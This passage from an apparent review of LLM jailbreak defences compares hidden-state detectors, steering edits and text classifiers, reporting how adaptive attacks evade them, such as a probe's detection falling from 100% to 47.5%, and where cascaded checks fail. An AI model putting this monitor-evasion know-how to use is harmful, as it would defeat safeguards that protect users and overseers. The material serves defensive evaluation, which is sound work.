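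Derya and Sunar also tried two adaptive attacks on RTV, with 100 requests each. The stronger one succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Given the small sample, its true success rate could be from about 3% to 14%. The 53% figure for JBShield leaves out 12 requests for which the attack produced no prompt, so comparing it with RTV's 7% slightly exaggerates the improvement. Counting all 100 requests, the attack on JBShield succeeded 47% of the time.

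There are also reasons to doubt that 7% is close to the worst case. The published formula for the adaptive attacks doesn't match their description, so the attacks may have been weaker than intended. Derya and Sunar argue that weakening refusal conflicts with keeping the fingerprint of a harmless prompt. But harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, so it isn't obvious that these aims conflict. Having to match the usual pattern at several layers and tokens at once is a more convincing obstacle for an attacker.

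All the results come from Llama 3 8B, and an operator would have to choose new layers for another model. RTV only detects jailbreaks. An operator could block the prompts it flags or use the flag to trigger an edit, but the success rates above don't measure how well such an edit would work.

### Following a prompt through every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from JBShield's) extends the idea to all layers. Its detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.

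If the ten closest references are all harmless, their average rank is 5.5. If 30 harmful references are closer than any harmless one, the ten closest harmless references have an average rank of at least 35.5. A harmless prompt usually has low ranks throughout the model. Jailbreaks tend to be near harmful references at some layers and near harmless ones at others, especially towards the end. MTK learns the usual sequences of ranks from harmless prompts and flags unusual ones, so it doesn't need jailbreak examples either.

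Across ten attacks and four models, the detector's average AUROC was 0.94. In a separate test, it caught 95% of GCG prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The 2% figure may be too low, because 200 of the harmless references came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the dangerous-looking prompts.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a prompt in an adaptive attack both gets a harmful answer and escapes detection. The estimate was 17% on Llama 2 7B and 13% on Vicuna 7B, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for four older detectors. They left out JBShield because it needs jailbreak examples.

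These estimates assume that an attack's success is unrelated to whether it is detected. On Llama 2, 72% of the prompts drew harmful answers and MTK missed 24% of all prompts, so the estimate is 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%. If all the prompts that MTK missed drew harmful answers, the true figure would be 24%, still far below the older detectors' average. MTK is harder to attack with standard search methods because ranks change in jumps, but a better search might find prompts that evade it.

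Monitoring the hidden states while the model writes its answer hasn't reliably stopped attackers who know about the monitor. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), adaptive attacks on such a monitor succeeded up to 30% of the time on a Llama model and 52.5% on a Mistral model. In one test on Llama, the monitor stopped every attack but also every harmless answer, so an adaptive success rate of zero can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

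### How the edits themselves hold up

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer, which corrects hidden states that leave a learned safe region, against nine fixed attacks and one adaptive attack. The table gives success rates without the edit, then with it.

| Model | Nine fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
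| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

BarrierSteer looks nearly perfect against fixed attacks on every model. Against the adaptive attack, it works very well on Llama 2 but poorly on Gemma 2, where the result also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five runs. Some of the gap between the fixed and adaptive results may arise because the training data included the nine fixed attacks but not the adaptive one.

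A stronger edit resists the adaptive attack better but harms ordinary use. Tran and colleagues varied the strength α on Qwen 2 1.5B:

| Strength | Adaptive attack success | XSTest prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62% | 28% | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8 |

The first increase, to 0.01, prevents more than half of the successful attacks and hardly changes over-refusal or the MMLU score, but it lowers the GSM8K score from about 25% to 13%. Each further gain in security makes the model refuse many more harmless prompts.

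Chen and colleagues' defence, trained on simulated jailbreak states, had a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Mistral 7B, its average harmfulness score for GCG rose from 7.1% with fixed prompts to 12.6% when the attacker could test prompts against the defended model, and to 15.5% when the attacker also had access to the defence's internals. The undefended model scored 63.3%. This looks better than most of BarrierSteer's results, but the result covers one model and one type of attack, and a harmfulness score isn't the same as a success rate. Mistral also refused 21% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts with the defence, compared with 2% without it.

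### Classifiers outside the model

A separate classifier that reads the prompt or the answer as text doesn't depend on the hidden states of the model it protects, so an attack that changes those states may not affect the classifier's output. The operator can also update the classifier without changing the model, and can use it to protect a commercial model whose internals they can't see.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules* (2026) provides some evidence from prompt injection. A hidden-state probe caught 100% of injections before an adaptive attack and 47.5% after it, while a text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%. But the attacker targeted only the probe, so the test doesn't show that text classifiers are harder to fool. PIGuard, a text filter for prompt injections, was among the defences in the Qwen 3 comparison that did well on fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of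 adaptive ones.

External classifiers also have drawbacks. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge prompts, was the best alternative to MTK in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, but it flagged 55% of the harmless prompts that look dangerous. Running a second model on every exchange also takes a lot of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, notes that probes avoid much of this by reusing numbers the main model has already computed.

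An operator can use both the probe and the classifier. In the prompt-injection test, the probe missed 52.5% of the adaptive prompts and the classifier missed 40%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 21%, so acting on either alarm would catch 79%. This would also raise the false-alarm rate from 5% for each alone to nearly 10%. An attacker who knew about both could probably evade them more often than this estimate. Derya and Sunar also suggest adding an analysis of the text's meaning to hidden-state detectors, which might catch the PAIR prompts that RTV misses.

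*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, tests such a combination on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best linear probe was almost as robust as a classifier built on a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with the small classifier gave better protection than the classifier alone and used 100 times less computation. The testers wrote their prompts before this test, so the result doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who knows about the combination.

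The savings depend on a first check that uses little compute and decides which exchanges need the second, more compute-intensive one. If the first check misses an attack, the second never runs. JBShield's requirement for two alarms has the same weakness. An operator can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for the first check, because a false alarm there only triggers the second check, not a refusal.
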